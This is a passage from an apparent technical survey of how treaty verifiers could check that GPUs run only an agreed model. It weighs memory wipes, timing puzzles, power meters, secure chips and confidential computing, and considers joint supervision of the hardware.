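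Some hashes would be quick to recompute after the prover deleted them, so the machine has to discard those and store only the rest. In one calculation, filling 130 GiB with 4.4 billion stored hashes required computing 9.1 trillion, which would take 61 hours. Amodo Design shortened this considerably by dividing the memory into smaller chunks. Recreating a stored hash in the main memory then takes at least 65,536 hash computations, more than the roughly 40,900 the processor can do within the one-millisecond deadline.

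That margin is only 1.6, so an undeclared second processor could defeat the check. A shorter deadline would help. The firm chose one millisecond as a cautious upper limit, but reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds.

Scaling up from these smaller tests, the firm estimates that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes excluding its disks and over 24 hours including them. The disks are slow because they sustain their advertised speed only briefly. The drive it tested could write 4,000 MB/s at first but averaged 160 MiB/s over a full terabyte. A GB200 tray has about 15 TB of disk space.

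Forty-three minutes once a day is 3% of the machine's time, well within the note's limit. But the faster wipe helps only if there are no disks, because otherwise the prover can copy its hidden data to one beforehand. Amodo Design is considering data centres that keep storage away from the GPUs. The verifier also has to wipe connected machines at the same time or disconnect them. By Cankaya's figures, data can be fetched from a fast disk in under 6 microseconds and from a neighbouring machine's memory in one or two, so a one-millisecond deadline can't rule out the use of either.

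Proofs of space use similar techniques but show only that the prover has set aside at least a certain amount of storage. A prover with 200 GB can pass a proof for 99 GB and still have 101 GB free. A proof of secure erasure has to fill the entire machine, so the verifier must know the machine's capacity. Pietrzak's version of proofs of space, which lets the prover keep its own data in the storage it sets aside, is even less suitable here because that data could be a secret model.

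A proof of space can continue indefinitely, but the prover must replace the filler before an erased machine is useful again. After a wipe, the prover would reload the approved weights under the verifier's supervision, leaving roughly 9 GB free on an 80 GB card running the 8-bit Llama. If no users' conversations filled that memory, the prover could use it to train a model with about 560 million weights until the next wipe.

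### Timing puzzles and electricity

A verifier can also give a GPU tasks and see whether other work slows it down. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tests four kinds:

- searching for an input whose hash falls below a target, which occupies many cores and much of the memory
- long chains of steps that the GPU can't do in parallel
- large matrix products, which load the units that AI models use most
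- hashing a large block of data, which is fast only if the data is in the GPU's own memory

The study finds that delays in these tasks can reveal patterns of use, but it presents the delays as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs", and they do not guarantee a detection rate.

The search puzzle is an imprecise test because its solving time depends on luck. The standard deviation of the time is about as large as the average, so the average of n puzzles has a relative error of about 1/√n. If hidden work takes 10% of the GPU, the average time rises by 11%. After 400 puzzles the error is still 5%, about half the rise. Matrix products take nearly the same time on every run, so timing a few should be enough to detect the same slowdown.

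However, the prover could pause its hidden work whenever a task arrives. The memory test is more useful against this, because the prover still has to store the paused training run's data. If the task fills the memory, the prover has to move that data elsewhere and bring it back. It has to move the approved model too, so frequent tests would interrupt honest inference.

Electricity measurements don't interrupt anything. In Kimpson's tests, described earlier, the monitor gave declared work scores from 0.39 to 0.68 and undeclared work scores from 0.66 to 0.71. The ranges overlap slightly, so a threshold that avoids every false alarm would miss some undeclared work. The monitor also has to learn every kind of permitted work in advance. It flagged all prompt processing when it had not learned to recognise it.

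An owner could try to imitate the expected signal. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that the owner controls the numbers, formats, clock speeds and idle states, all of which can change how much energy an operation takes. Its analysis also depends on separate evidence that the declared work ran, which recomputation could provide.

### Secure hardware in place of obfuscation

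In the note's scheme, obfuscation hides a key from the machine's owner. A chip that the owner cannot open could hide it with far less computation. *OBSCURE*, by Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a system built around a small chip of this kind. The main processor stores encrypted values and sends a few at a time to the chip, which decrypts them, runs a few instructions and encrypts the results, almost exactly as the obfuscated step does in the note's scheme.

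If the chip resists tampering, the system achieves virtual black-box security, which no software method can provide for programs in general. The chip also rejects values from the wrong instruction or a different run, which prevents the mix-and-match attacks discussed earlier. Mercadier and colleagues demonstrated the system on a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

Llama would still be too slow. If each call to the chip took one microsecond and did ten operations, a token would take about four hours. That is far less than the 3,300 years estimated for obfuscation, but more than 300,000 times the note's limit. The chip also keeps no record between calls, so it probably wouldn't stop a prover from deleting intermediate results and recreating them later.

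Confidential computing protects a whole GPU instead. As *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains, the GPU works with a processor that runs a virtual machine and encrypts its memory, so the host's operating system and administrators can't read it. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. If a GPU could run only the attested inference software, and kept attesting to it, the verifier would have exclusivity without filler or masks.

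The overhead should be modest for the reference workload, because most of it comes from encrypting data that moves between the processor and the GPU, and little data moves once Llama's weights are in GPU memory. Loading models or moving large caches would slow down more. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, rates attested inference as "near-term" and suggests that companies could comply with a requirement for it within two to three years.

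These systems mainly protect a customer from the company that hosts the machine. Under a treaty, the verifier needs protection from an owner who holds the chip and has a government's resources to attack it. Designers often exclude this case. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026), for example, leaves physical attacks and side-channel leaks out of scope. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* notes that NVIDIA's confidential mode does not cover advanced physical attacks either, and that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's enclaves and have defeated the GPU mode at low cost.

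An owner who extracted a chip's signing key could run anything and forge the attestations. The verifier must also trust the manufacturer. A Chinese verifier, for example, would have to believe that an American company had not given the US government a way to forge attestations. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build AI chips that two rival states can both trust.

### What the verifier has to trust

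If someone repaired the obfuscation scheme, the verifier would have to trust its cryptographic assumptions and know the machine's memory and speed. The alternatives require further trust:

| Method | What the verifier must also trust |
|---|---|
| Recomputing a sample | Its own computers in the sealed room, and the completeness of the record |
| Network tap | The tap and its cabling, and the guards and sensors that rule out other channels |
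| Memory wipe | The inventory of every place that can store data, and the isolation of the machine during the wipe |
| Timing puzzles | That the prover has no faster hardware or method for the tasks |
| Current or power meter | The meter, and that the prover can't imitate the expected signal |
| Secure chip or confidential GPU | The manufacturer, and the chip's resistance to its owner |

Most of these depend on people having access to the data centre. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters and what they touch, and random inspections of the equipment.

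### The case for joint supervision

If inspectors have to be present anyway, the two governments could take a simpler approach and put the GPUs in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would together set up each one as a server for the agreed model. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* raises this objection to its own project and concedes that it makes the original problem poorly motivated. Its only reply is that some similar problem may still need a software solution, and that finding one should be the top priority for researchers in the area.

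Cankaya doesn't discuss the Greenland proposal, but the requirements in the working paper suggest where joint set-up would be inadequate. The system should work with existing data centres within weeks or months, preferably for less than 1% of the hardware's cost. It should also keep users' data and companies' secrets away from the other side. Technicians could travel to existing data centres, but a company would not want a foreign government's technician to install its unpublished model. Software updates are also frequent, and each one would require another joint visit.

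Apart from users' privacy, none of this applies to the note's own example, because Llama's weights are public and the agreed software need not change. Joint set-up would still need guards to prevent later tampering, and both sides would have to trust the chips, but the tap and the memory wipe need guards too. For a single public model on known machines, two governments that can agree to guard a tap could probably also agree to install the server together, which would require much less cryptography.
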